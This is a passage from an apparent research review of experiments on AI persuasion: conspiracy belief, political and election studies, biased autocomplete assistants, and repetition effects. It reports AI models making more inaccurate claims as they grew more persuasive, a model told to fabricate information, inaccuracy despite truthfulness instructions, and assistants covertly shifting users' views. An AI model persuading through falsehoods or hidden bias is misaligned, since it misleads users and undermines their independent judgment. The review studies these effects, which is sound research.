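| Just-the-Facts | GPT-4 has instructions to inform, with no mention of persuading | 127 | 11.6 |
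| Concise | GPT-4 keeps its replies as short as it can | 137 | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Participants expect a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence leaves out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rate the sentence before describing their evidence in detail | 137 | 10.3 |

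Only the No Facts group clearly differed from the baseline group. The gap, adjusted for initial belief, was 7.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4). Among people who started above 50, 16.5% of the baseline group ended below 50, compared with 5.7% of the No Facts group.

Everyone in the first experiment had a persuasive conversation, but the second included a control group of 203 people who chatted with an AI about firefighters, American medical care, or cats and dogs. Their belief in their conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points. If ratings drifted by the same amount in the first experiment, the conversation itself reduced belief by about 9.5 points with facts and 2.4 points without them. By the counterfactual definition, about 7 of the 9.5 points, or three quarters, would then be argument-driven.

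That fraction is very rough because the interval around the gap is wide and the control group comes from a different experiment. It also assumes that the No Facts conversation differed from the baseline conversation only in its reasons, but the two also differed in other ways.

### What the No Facts prompt changed

According to the prompt, GPT-4 "MUST NOT use rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" or any other strategy based on reasons, but it had to make clear that it believed the theory was false.

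The resulting conversations were a third shorter than the baseline conversations and contained an average of 0.7 specific, checkable claims, compared with about 13. GPT-4o rated the first message of each conversation and found appeals to credible sources in 80% of baseline messages and 2% of No Facts messages, and appeals to expert consensus in 63% and 3%. GPT-4 instead used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. For example, it asked one person who thought the US government had orchestrated the September 11 attacks to imagine the heartache of the victims' families.

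Some of these changes probably make the 7-point gap too large as a measure of argument-driven change. Along with the arguments, the prompt removed expert consensus, which can be good evidence but can also work as a cue or as social proof. The stories may also have annoyed people who had just explained their reasons and got no answer to them. When participants explained why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them, 24% of the No Facts group complained that it was superficial or off topic, compared with 4% of the other groups. One wrote that it "didn't really address my questions." Part of the gap may come from a poor case putting people off, as with the weak razor advertisement.

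Other features of the conversations make the gap too small, because the No Facts prompt didn't remove all reasoning. One person believed that an ancient group controls society. GPT-4 told them to think about how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, and then to imagine a global group keeping huge secrets for centuries. That is one of the better arguments against large conspiracies, and the person's belief fell from 75 to 50. So some of the change in the No Facts group was argument-driven too.

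There is no good way to tell which of these errors is larger. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt removed several features at once, and they advise reading "facts" as a set of properties that tend to occur together.

### What the other comparisons could detect

The table leaves open whether anything besides facts matters, because each of the other six comparisons could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the baseline effect. If GPT-4's friendly manner accounted for 3 of the 10.9 points, the experiment would probably have missed it.

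The Just-the-Facts group is the most relevant here. Its prompt reduced GPT-4's rapport-building by 1.4 standard deviations in GPT-4o's ratings, yet belief fell about as much as in the baseline. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.7 points worse than the baseline to 4.9 points better. These conversations also contained more factual claims, an average of 33 rather than 26, which could have made up for some of the lost rapport. The prompt did not mention persuasion, but it told GPT-4 to explain why the theory's claims were true or false and to address the participant's own claims in detail, so it did not remove the case against the theory.

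Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97% that each of the six versions kept at least half of the baseline effect. Rapport or length is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the change, but either could have contributed a few points.

### Why the paths add up to more than the effect

Costello and colleagues also looked for features of the messages that were associated with larger changes in belief. They had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message on 16 persuasion strategies, then combined strategies that tended to occur together into five groups. They then fitted a path model to data from 658 participants in the Baseline, No Facts, Just-the-Facts and Concise conditions.

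For each group of strategies, the model estimates how much the No Facts prompt changed the use of those strategies (a) and how much further belief fell with each additional unit of use (b). The units are standard deviations. The indirect path is again a × b, and a negative value means a smaller reduction in belief than in the baseline.

| Group of strategies | a | b | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | −2.28 | 4.85 | −11.07 |
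| Sources and experts | −0.97 | 3.24 | −3.14 |
| Stories, metaphors and examples | 1.30 | −1.09 | −1.42 |
| Harms and empathy | 0.38 | −0.83 | −0.31 |
| Rapport and common ground | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| **Sum of the indirect paths** | | | **−15.96** |
| **Direct effect** | | | **+7.86** |
| **Total effect** | | | **−8.10** |

Facts and sources predicted larger changes in belief. The other three groups of strategies, including rapport, had no statistically significant association with belief change.

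The indirect paths add up to 16 points, although the two groups differed by only 8. (The 8-point difference is slightly larger than the 7.2 points above because the model leaves out some participants.) The direct effect has the opposite sign and cancels about half of the indirect effects. Taken literally, a positive direct effect means that some other feature of the No Facts prompt made GPT-4 nearly 8 points more persuasive. No such feature is obvious, and the 95% interval for the direct effect just includes zero.

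More likely, a slope of 4.85 is too steep for such a large change. The model estimates this slope, b, from the fairly small differences between messages written under the same prompt, then applies it to No Facts messages, which scored 2.3 standard deviations below the baseline on facts and evidence. The paper's supplement describes this as largely an extrapolation. If the direct effect were zero and the other paths stayed the same, the slope for facts would have to be about 1.4.

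Confounding could also make the slope too steep. GPT-4 wrote its first message in reply to the participant's own reasons. Someone who thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave gives GPT-4 a specific point to rebut, and may also be easier to persuade than someone with a vague suspicion of elites. The statistical model adjusts for how strongly people believed their theory but not for which theory it was. Across the evidence-based groups in both experiments, belief in a staged moon landing fell by about 21 points. Belief in theories about MKUltra, a real CIA mind-control program, did not fall at all, though only 17 people chose one.

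Having GPT-4o rate the messages also doesn't fully remove the risk that a participant's new attitude affects the ratings. GPT-4o's input included the whole conversation, so later replies that suggested the participant was changing their mind could have influenced its rating of the first message.

Costello and colleagues report that facts and evidence account for 69% of the summed indirect paths (11.07 divided by 15.96). This doesn't mean that facts caused 69% of the effect, since dividing the same path by the total effect would give 137%. The model can show which message features went with larger changes, but the randomized comparison between No Facts and the baseline is much better evidence about causes.

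### More facts and less accuracy

Researchers can also tell an AI to use more facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue before and after a conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

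The researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they asked it only to be as persuasive as possible. In others, they asked it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, show that other people agreed, or draw out the person's views before arguing. In the information prompt, they asked it to present many facts and pieces of evidence.

The information prompt shifted opinion most, by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next best prompt shifted opinion 1.4 points more than the basic one, while the prompts about moral values and listening first shifted it less.

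Hackenburg and colleagues then measured information density by having GPT-4o count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

The prompts were randomly assigned, but the number of claims was not. To attribute the persuasion to the claims, we have to assume that the prompts changed opinions only through the number of claims. This is doubtful when one prompt produces stories and another produces remarks about what other people think. The correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

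In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues also found that the number of specific factual claims in a conversation did not predict how much belief fell. Their Concise group received about a third fewer claims than the baseline group and changed at least as much. Perhaps a few facts are enough when they answer a person's own stated reasons, whereas political opinions respond to a larger number of considerations. Alternatively, some of the political effect may arise because a long list of facts makes an AI seem knowledgeable.

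Hackenburg and colleagues also had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It rated 81% as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. With the information prompt, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the corresponding figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.

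The same tradeoff appeared when the researchers changed the models. They trained a second model to predict which of several candidate replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot used that reply. For open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training shifted opinion by 15.9 points. They averaged 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conditions.

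In one exception, training open-source models on earlier successful conversations made their claims more accurate but not measurably more persuasive. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the accuracy figures may not hold for current ones.

False claims could be a cause of the extra persuasion or a side effect of demanding so many facts. To test this, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a very weak test. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, which is better evidence. False claims therefore don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones, though they could still be about as persuasive.

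### Election campaigns without facts

Conspiracy theories usually have a factual answer, while the choice of a political candidate depends partly on values, so facts might matter less in an election. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) included a version without facts in its experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

The AI argued for one of two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. In the no-facts version, the AI was prompted to avoid facts, evidence and reason-based strategies.

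| Candidate the AI supported | Shift toward that candidate with facts | Shift without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Removing facts cut the shift by about half in Canada. In Poland, it cut the shift by nearly two thirds for Trzaskowski and by about nine tenths for Nawrocki. These reductions are similar to the one for conspiracy beliefs, so facts seem to matter about as much whether or not the question has a factual answer.

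Lin and colleagues found that when the AI supported Nawrocki without facts, his supporters moved 3.3 points toward Trzaskowski. Arguing for him without facts apparently hurt him, at least among people who already liked him. The difference between 5.2 and 0.4 for Nawrocki therefore reflects both the benefit of using facts and the harm of arguing without them.

The results for vote choice were also less consistent. When the AI argued for Poilievre, the share of participants who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 without. For Carney, and for both Polish candidates in the first round, removing facts made no statistically reliable difference to vote choice. Effects on voting intentions are harder to detect than effects on a 100-point scale, so the experiments may just have been too small to detect a difference.

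The no-facts prompts in these experiments removed much the same bundle as the one in the conspiracy experiment. Because the studies agree, the result is less likely to be a fluke, but they don't show which part of the bundle matters. The studies are also not fully independent, since David Rand is an author of all three and several of his coauthors worked on two.

### Strong arguments compared with weak ones

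An older method from psychology avoids some of these problems by giving half the participants strong arguments and the other half weak ones. The two messages can then have the same number of arguments, the same length and the same conclusion, so researchers don't need stories to fill the gaps.

Researchers usually prepare such messages with a method from Petty and Cacioppo. They write many arguments for a position and ask test readers to read them carefully and list their thoughts. Arguments that produce mostly favorable thoughts go into the strong message, and those that produce mostly unfavorable thoughts go into the weak one. The researchers then use the two messages in the main experiment, with new participants.

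Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, objects that this approach often defines an argument's strength by how well it persuades. Arguments are classed as strong because careful readers responded well to them, so it is circular to then find that careful readers are more persuaded by strong arguments. The result also doesn't explain what makes an argument strong or how to write one.

Despite this objection, the method can still serve its original purpose, which was to measure how much people think about a message. If distraction shrinks the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, the distracted readers were probably paying less attention to the content, whatever "strong" means. The circularity becomes a problem when researchers treat that difference as evidence that people respond to good reasoning.

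One of the razor advertisements promised twice as many close shaves, and the other promised a design that suits the bathroom. The first promise is much better, but the advertisement gave readers little reason to believe it, so an invented figure would have persuaded them equally well.

To avoid this circularity, someone has to judge the arguments by a standard other than their effect on readers. In a study of the congestion charge, both versions of the chatbot could say that traffic fell by 15% after a charge began. One version would compare ten cities over five years with similar cities that had no charge. The other would compare one city's traffic in the week before a school holiday with its traffic during the holiday. Both arguments include a specific number, a comparison and about the same amount of detail, but only the ten-city comparison is good evidence that the charge works.

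People with training in statistics could rate how well each version supports the conclusion, without knowing which one persuaded more. They should also check that the versions are equally clear and vivid and give the same impression of expertise. If support for the charge then rose equally in both groups, the chatbot's figures would have persuaded people whether or not the figures were good evidence. That would be an important result even if the reason was that most people couldn't tell good evidence from bad.

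### Facts, causes and good reasoning

People who say that AI persuades with facts may mean that its messages contained facts, that the facts caused the attitude change, or that good reasoning caused it.

The claim counts show that the messages contained factual claims, many of them inaccurate, but they don't show what caused the attitude change. Participants who changed their minds about a conspiracy theory usually credited the AI's facts and logic, but people often can't tell what influenced them, so their explanations don't establish the cause either.

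The randomized comparisons support the second claim, but they don't show which part of the arguments mattered. In all three countries, removing the facts, reasoning and sources together removed a large part of the change, so something in that bundle was a cause. It may have been the facts themselves, the citation of experts, or the experience of getting an answer to one's own points. Facts seem most likely to be the main cause, because the effect persisted when the AI built much less rapport or wrote half as much.

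None of the studies properly tested the third claim, because none varied how well the evidence supported the conclusion while holding the amount of evidence constant. Their results are still suggestive.

Comparing false theories with theories that may be partly true gives a hint that the facts did more than sound impressive. Costello and colleagues used a web-searching AI model to judge the participants' theories, and it classified 906 of the 1,290 as false or mostly false. Among participants who held those theories, belief fell by 13.4 points in the baseline group and 2.9 points in the No Facts group. That gap of 10.5 points is larger than the 7.2 points for the whole sample. If the groups had a similar mix of theories, the gap for the other theories must have been close to zero. Facts that worked only by sounding impressive should have reduced belief in those more plausible theories too.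 But only around 40 people in the No Facts group held one of them, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

The content of the messages is weaker evidence in the same direction. Belief fell further when a larger share of the AI's claims stated implications of the theory, for example that thousands of people would have had to keep a secret for 50 years. The share of claims that gave specific facts was not reliably related to the size of the change. But the AI chose its claims to suit each participant, so confounding could explain this pattern too.

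The election experiments suggest the opposite. In every country, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it supported the candidate on the political right, even though the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful (Nature Asia, 2025). Yet it moved people toward Poilievre about as much as toward Carney, and toward Nawrocki about as much as toward Trzaskowski. If voters could reliably tell good evidence from bad, the less accurate campaigns should have done worse. The candidates differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy. Together with the falling accuracy in the British experiments, though, it gives some reason to doubt that people were responding to the quality of the evidence.

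## Keep the arguments and change the delivery

If researchers take the arguments out of a conversation, they have to replace them with something else. They can avoid this problem by keeping the arguments and changing how people receive them. If people who discuss a congestion charge with a chatbot change their attitudes more than people who read the same arguments in a leaflet, the content of the arguments can't explain the whole effect.

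The extra movement could still be argument-driven. A conversation may make people fond of the chatbot or expose them to its claim more often, but it may also make them think about traffic figures they would have skimmed in a leaflet. To tell these apart, researchers would also have to deliver weak reasons in both formats. The numbers in this invented example are points of added support for the charge.

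| | Leaflet | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reasons | 7 | 10 |
| Weak reasons, if conversation makes people think harder | 3 | 2 |
| Weak reasons, if conversation persuades regardless of the reasons | 3 | 6 |

If conversation makes people think harder, strong reasons add 4 points more than weak ones in the leaflet and 8 more in the conversation, so the conversation's advantage is argument-driven. If conversation persuades regardless of the reasons, strong reasons add the same 4 points in both formats, and the advantage is exposure-driven. None of the experiments below included weak reasons in both formats, so they can show whether delivery matters but not which kind of change it adds.

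### Conversations and static messages

In their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues twice compared the effect of a conversation to that of a static message, a fixed 200-word text that participants read but couldn't reply to. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. With each model, the static message shifted opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10.

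Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear advantage for conversation. In both of their experiments, they randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of four treatments:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to what the participant had reported at the start of the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn motivational interview

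They predicted that the treatments would become more persuasive in that order. But the two messages and the direct conversation had similar effects on attitudes and on willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the AI's position.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The treatments typically shifted attitudes by about 3 points, and an advantage of 41% to 52% over a 3-point message is only 1.2 to 1.6 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed an advantage of the same relative size. Their treatments also lasted a few minutes at most, while the British conversations averaged nine minutes. Still, the single messages sometimes did better than the conversations, which is weak evidence against a large advantage.

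The second conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues falls in between. GPT-5.2 either held a conversation with participants or sent them one message that addressed their own reasons for believing the theory. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message, and 1.4 in the control group. After adjustment for initial belief, the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%. This means the conversation was about 27% more persuasive than the message, though the true figure could plausibly be anything from zero to about 70%. That range includes both British results.

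Some of the gap may also depend on who finished the experiment. About 5% of people who started in the conversation group dropped out, compared with fewer than 1% in the message group. When the researchers counted every dropout as unchanged, the gap shrank from about 2.8 points to 2.2.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) came closer to using the same arguments in each format. Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, asked Americans whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants, and excluded anyone who chose the midpoint of the seven-point scale. The study aimed to move the rest toward that midpoint. One group chatted with GPT-4o, which had a list of ten arguments, five for each side. Another chatted with a person who had the same list and would earn a dollar for changing their partner's opinion. A third group only read the list.

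Opinions moved toward the midpoint in all three groups. They moved most in the group that read the list, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With about 280 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for any format. It also had no untreated group. People who start away from the midpoint tend to drift toward it when they answer again, so some of the movement may not be persuasion.

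A smaller experiment found no difference either. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, had 200 Hebrew speakers either read paragraphs about five policy questions or discuss the questions on Telegram. People who talked to a bot changed 19.2% of their yes-or-no answers, and people who read a bot's paragraphs changed 18.4%. But each group had only 50 people, and the interval around the first figure runs from about 1% to 38%, so the experiment could have missed a large difference.

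| Study | Static text | Advantage of conversation | Format with more arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200-word message | 41% and 52% | Probably the conversation |
| Costello and colleagues | One message about the person's own reasons | About 27%, possibly zero | Probably the conversation |
| Argyle and colleagues | One generic or tailored message | None detected | Similar core arguments |
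| Walter | List of ten arguments | None detected | The static text |
| Havin and Kleinman | One paragraph per question | None detected | Unclear |

Together, the results suggest that conversation has a moderate advantage that small studies, or studies with small effects, can easily miss. The British result deserves the most weight because it comes from by far the largest experiments and appeared with two models. But it is one of the comparisons in which the formats probably differed in content.

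### Did the conversations contain more arguments?

The British conversations lasted seven turns on average, while 200 words take about a minute to read. The comparison doesn't adjust for the number of claims, so if the AI used the extra turns to give more evidence, the conversation's advantage could still be argument-driven.

A rough calculation suggests that extra claims don't explain all of conversation's advantage over a static message. Across the British prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, GPT-4o would have needed about 10 more claims in conversation than in its static message to gain 2.9 points, and GPT-4.5 12 more to gain 3.6. The average conversation across all conditions contained fewer than six claims. However, these two models may have made more claims than average, and the 0.3 figure is only a correlation.

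*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives more weight to the number of claims, and links AI's advantage over human persuaders to how much information it can deliver in a conversation. Persuasion was also more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. This is somewhat at odds with length alone being the explanation, because equally long conversations should then be equally persuasive, however many claims they contain. But the study did not randomly assign the number of claims, and persuaders may make more claims to people who are already receptive.

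The conspiracy experiments suggest the opposite. GPT-5.2 could present evidence over several replies in a conversation, but a single message still had most of the conversation's effect. This fits the result for the Concise group, which also heard fewer claims.

In Walter's experiment, readers of the static text saw all ten arguments, while a typical AI conversation included only four of them and one other. The conversation did about as well with half as many arguments, so it may have been more persuasive per argument. Alternatively, a few arguments may have been enough, or seeing both sides at once may have pulled readers toward the middle. Attitudes moved less in conversations where the AI made more arguments. Walter suggests that the additional arguments contained little new information, but the AI may instead have kept arguing with people who resisted.

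The participants also enjoyed the AI conversations much more than the list and felt that the AI addressed their concerns better. If enjoyment strongly increased persuasion, the conversations should have been clearly more persuasive, unless their smaller number of arguments offset this effect.

### Tailored arguments

A conversation can also select arguments for a particular person, but tailoring them to general information about that person seems to add little. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from it, and Hackenburg and colleagues found an average gain of 0.4 points from giving the AI data such as the person's initial attitude, age or party.

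Answering someone's actual objection is different because it gives them a better reason to change their mind. If a woman opposes the congestion charge because she thinks it will hurt local shops, evidence about shop sales is more relevant to her than evidence about traffic. If a conversation uncovers that objection and answers it, its advantage over a static message with equally good evidence about something else would be argument-driven. Costello and colleagues' single message may have done so well because it already addressed the participant's own reasons, so a conversation had less to add.

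A better comparison would reuse the conversations. Researchers could record what the chatbot tells one participant, edit it into a continuous text with the same claims, and give it to a second participant who had raised the same objection beforehand. Both participants would get the same evidence, but only the first could reply. If the conversation still persuaded more than the text, neither the number of claims nor their relevance could easily explain the difference.

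### Writing with a biased assistant

Delivery can also change who puts the argument into words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to favor one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

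Several of the same researchers went further in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing. Each suggestion was about 24 words long, and participants could insert it by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

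On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favorable to testing than people who wrote alone, a difference of about 12% of the scale's range. The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than the static list did. Even the roughly 30% of assistant users who inserted no suggestions held views closer to the AI's.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. People who received these suggestions shifted toward the AI's position, and people who wrote alone did not.

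Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift.

The failed warnings are some evidence that trust in the assistant wasn't the main cause, because a warning should have reduced that trust. They don't help distinguish between the other explanations, because a warning doesn't make a sound argument for testing less sound or change the fact that people wrote an essay in favor of testing. People also didn't notice the bias, but this doesn't help either, since someone who found the suggestions convincing would probably also call them reasonable.

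### Self-persuasion, attention or exposure

Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude from the comparison with the static list that the assistant works partly by getting people to include its views in their own writing. This would be self-persuasion, which they say might happen in three ways. People may adjust their attitude to fit what they wrote because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their attitude from their essay. Or the writing may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily than the other's (biased scanning).

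*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes something close to biased scanning. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant searched their own memories for ideas less and spent more effort evaluating and developing the assistant's ideas. This makes self-persuasion more plausible, but it isn't strictly causal evidence about why attitudes change.

Walter's experiment also provides weak evidence of self-persuasion. The people who tried to persuade others to take a middle position moved toward the middle themselves, by 0.12 points on the seven-point scale, and their shift did not differ reliably from that of the people they were persuading. But they had also read the list and heard their partner's views, and the experiment again had no untreated group.

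The comparison with the static list can't establish self-persuasion, because the autocomplete group and the list group both wrote essays. They differed in how they received the AI's arguments. A reader can skim a list in a few seconds, but a suggestion appears mid-sentence and the writer has to decide whether to use it, which could make them pay closer attention to the arguments. The suggestions also keep appearing for as long as the person writes, so they could expose the writer to the claim that testing is good for longer and more often.

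The results from people who inserted no suggestions don't rule out self-persuasion, because those people could have rejected the AI's wording and still used its idea in a sentence of their own. They also selected themselves into this group and may differ from the average person who wrote alone, so the comparison is no longer randomized.

### An arm that would test for self-persuasion

Researchers could add a group that sees everything a writer sees but doesn't write. Each viewer would watch a replay of one writer's session, with the essay growing on the screen and the suggestions appearing when they did for the writer. Viewers would judge whether each suggestion fits the sentence, to keep their attention on the suggestions. The instructions would say that the essay was an exercise and may not reflect anyone's opinion, since viewers might otherwise be swayed by what the writer seems to believe.

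Writing an essay can also affect attitudes without any suggestions. The viewers therefore need their own comparison group, which watches replays of people writing alone. Suppose the topic is the congestion charge and the suggestions favor it. The average ratings might look like this:

| | No suggestions | Biased suggestions | Added by the suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who write | 40 | 50 | 10 |
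| People who watch a replay | 41 | 46 | 5 |

In this example, the suggestions add 10 points for writers and 5 for viewers, so about half of their effect depends on writing. If they added 10 points for viewers too, attention or exposure would be enough to explain the effect without self-persuasion. If they added almost nothing for viewers, self-persuasion would be the likely cause.

The main weakness is that judging a suggestion for someone else's essay may take less thought than deciding whether to use it in one's own. Researchers could test how many of the arguments each group remembers. If viewers remember fewer, some of the apparent effect of writing may come from differences in attention. Matching each viewer with a writer who had the same initial opinion would also help, because the suggestions respond to what the writer has typed.

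Giving weak reasons to half of each suggestion group would separate the effect of attention from that of exposure, because viewers who attend closely to the arguments should respond much more to strong reasons than to weak ones.

The same change would help classify self-persuasion among the writers. If writing adds 5 points with strong suggestions and nothing with weak ones, writers are probably developing reasons they find good, and the attitude change is argument-driven even though they did part of the arguing themselves. If writing adds 5 points either way, writing the essay is enough to produce the effect, whatever the quality of the AI's reasons.

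## Test for repetition and familiarity

People who talk or write with an AI usually see its main claim more often than they would in a leaflet. A chatbot defending a congestion charge might say in its first reply that the charge cuts traffic, repeat this after each objection, and end with it. Psychologists have studied the effect of repetition on belief since 1977, mostly with lists of trivia. Trivia is useful here because the statements come without reasons, so any increase in belief is exposure-driven.

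### The standard experiment

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, used the standard method with 567 British adults:

1. **Choosing statements.** The researchers needed claims that people could not easily identify as true or false. They had 77 other people rate 240 trivia statements, then kept the 64 true and 64 false ones with average ratings closest to the middle of the scale. One of the true ones was that the area between the eyebrows is called the glabella.
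2. **Exposure.** Each participant read 64 of the statements and sorted them by topic, such as geography or sports. The researchers did not ask whether the statements were true or mention that half were false.
3. **Delay.** The first test came immediately, and others followed after a day, a week and a month.
4. **Test.** In each test, participants rated 16 statements they had read and 16 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

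To measure the illusory truth effect, the researchers subtracted the average rating of new statements from the average rating of repeated ones. In the immediate test, repeated statements scored 0.67 points higher. Differences in plausibility between statements can't explain this result, because statements that were new to some participants were repeats for others.

### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). Here g is the average truth rating of repeated statements minus that of new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60%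 of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

This estimate includes a correction for small studies, which tended to report larger effects, perhaps because researchers did not publish disappointing results. Without the correction, the estimate would be 0.57, according to Ye, Attali and colleagues' *Supplementary Information*. The correction is less reliable when studies differ as much as these do.

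Many of the original reports also left out basic statistics. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, abandoned a planned meta-analysis for this reason. Ye and colleagues instead estimated the missing values, including standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effects. Other assumptions about those values give results between 0.35 and 0.44, so the missing statistics seem to matter less than the correction for small studies.

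The effect varied a lot with what people read and what they did when they first read it.

| Feature of the study | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People judged whether each statement was true when they first saw it | 0.10 |
| They did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| They only read or listened | 0.47 |
| Something indicated that the statement was true | 0.70 |
| Nothing indicated whether it was true | 0.43 |
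| Something indicated that it was false | −0.18 |
| The material was ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 |
| The material was news headlines | 0.17 |

The first row is probably the most relevant to chatbots. Someone arguing with a chatbot about the charge judges its claims as they come up, so repetition may have little effect. Someone who asks for help planning a trip and reads in passing that the charge cuts traffic may be more susceptible to repetition. But the protection from judging claims as they come up seems to fade after about two days, and it may partly come from people remembering their first rating and trying to be consistent.

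The negative figure means that repeated statements seemed less true than new ones when people had learned that the repeated ones were false. The effect may depend on how they learned this. Ye and colleagues report an effect of −0.90 (from only seven estimates) when people received a correction after the exposure phase, and 0.27 (from only five) when the statement had a "false" label. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference.

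Most of these comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly varied only one feature.

### More repetitions and longer delays

Ye and colleagues left out experiments that showed a statement several times before the test. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed statements up to 27 times. In their second experiment, 57 Americans saw trivia statements in random order, for four seconds each, and rated how interesting they were. A week later, they rated the statements' truth on a scale from 1 to 6.

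| Earlier encounters | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first encounter added 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, which means each repetition adds less than the one before. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 encounters were not statistically significant, but 57 people are too few to tell whether the curve flattens or keeps rising slowly.

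In a conversation, too much repetition might even reduce belief. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared between one and seven times. Repetition seemed to make the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which counteracted the gain. This explanation relies on a statistical model with the same weaknesses as other mediation analyses. Still, an interview in which someone promotes their own project resembles a persuasive chatbot more than a list of trivia does.

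The effect also fades over time. In the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, the difference between repeated and new statements fell from 0.67 points immediately to 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of new statements barely changed, so the difference shrank because ratings of repeated statements fell. About four-fifths of the effect had gone after a month, but the rest was still statistically reliable.

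Neither the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues nor an earlier one from 2010 found that the effect declined steadily with longer delays. Henderson and colleagues' result deserves more weight on this point because they tested the same people with the same procedure at every delay. The size of the effect at a given delay is less certain. Hassan and Barber found that a single encounter made a difference of 0.62 points a week later, more than twice the difference Henderson and colleagues found, even though Hassan and Barber used a shorter scale.

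### Opinions and unwelcome claims

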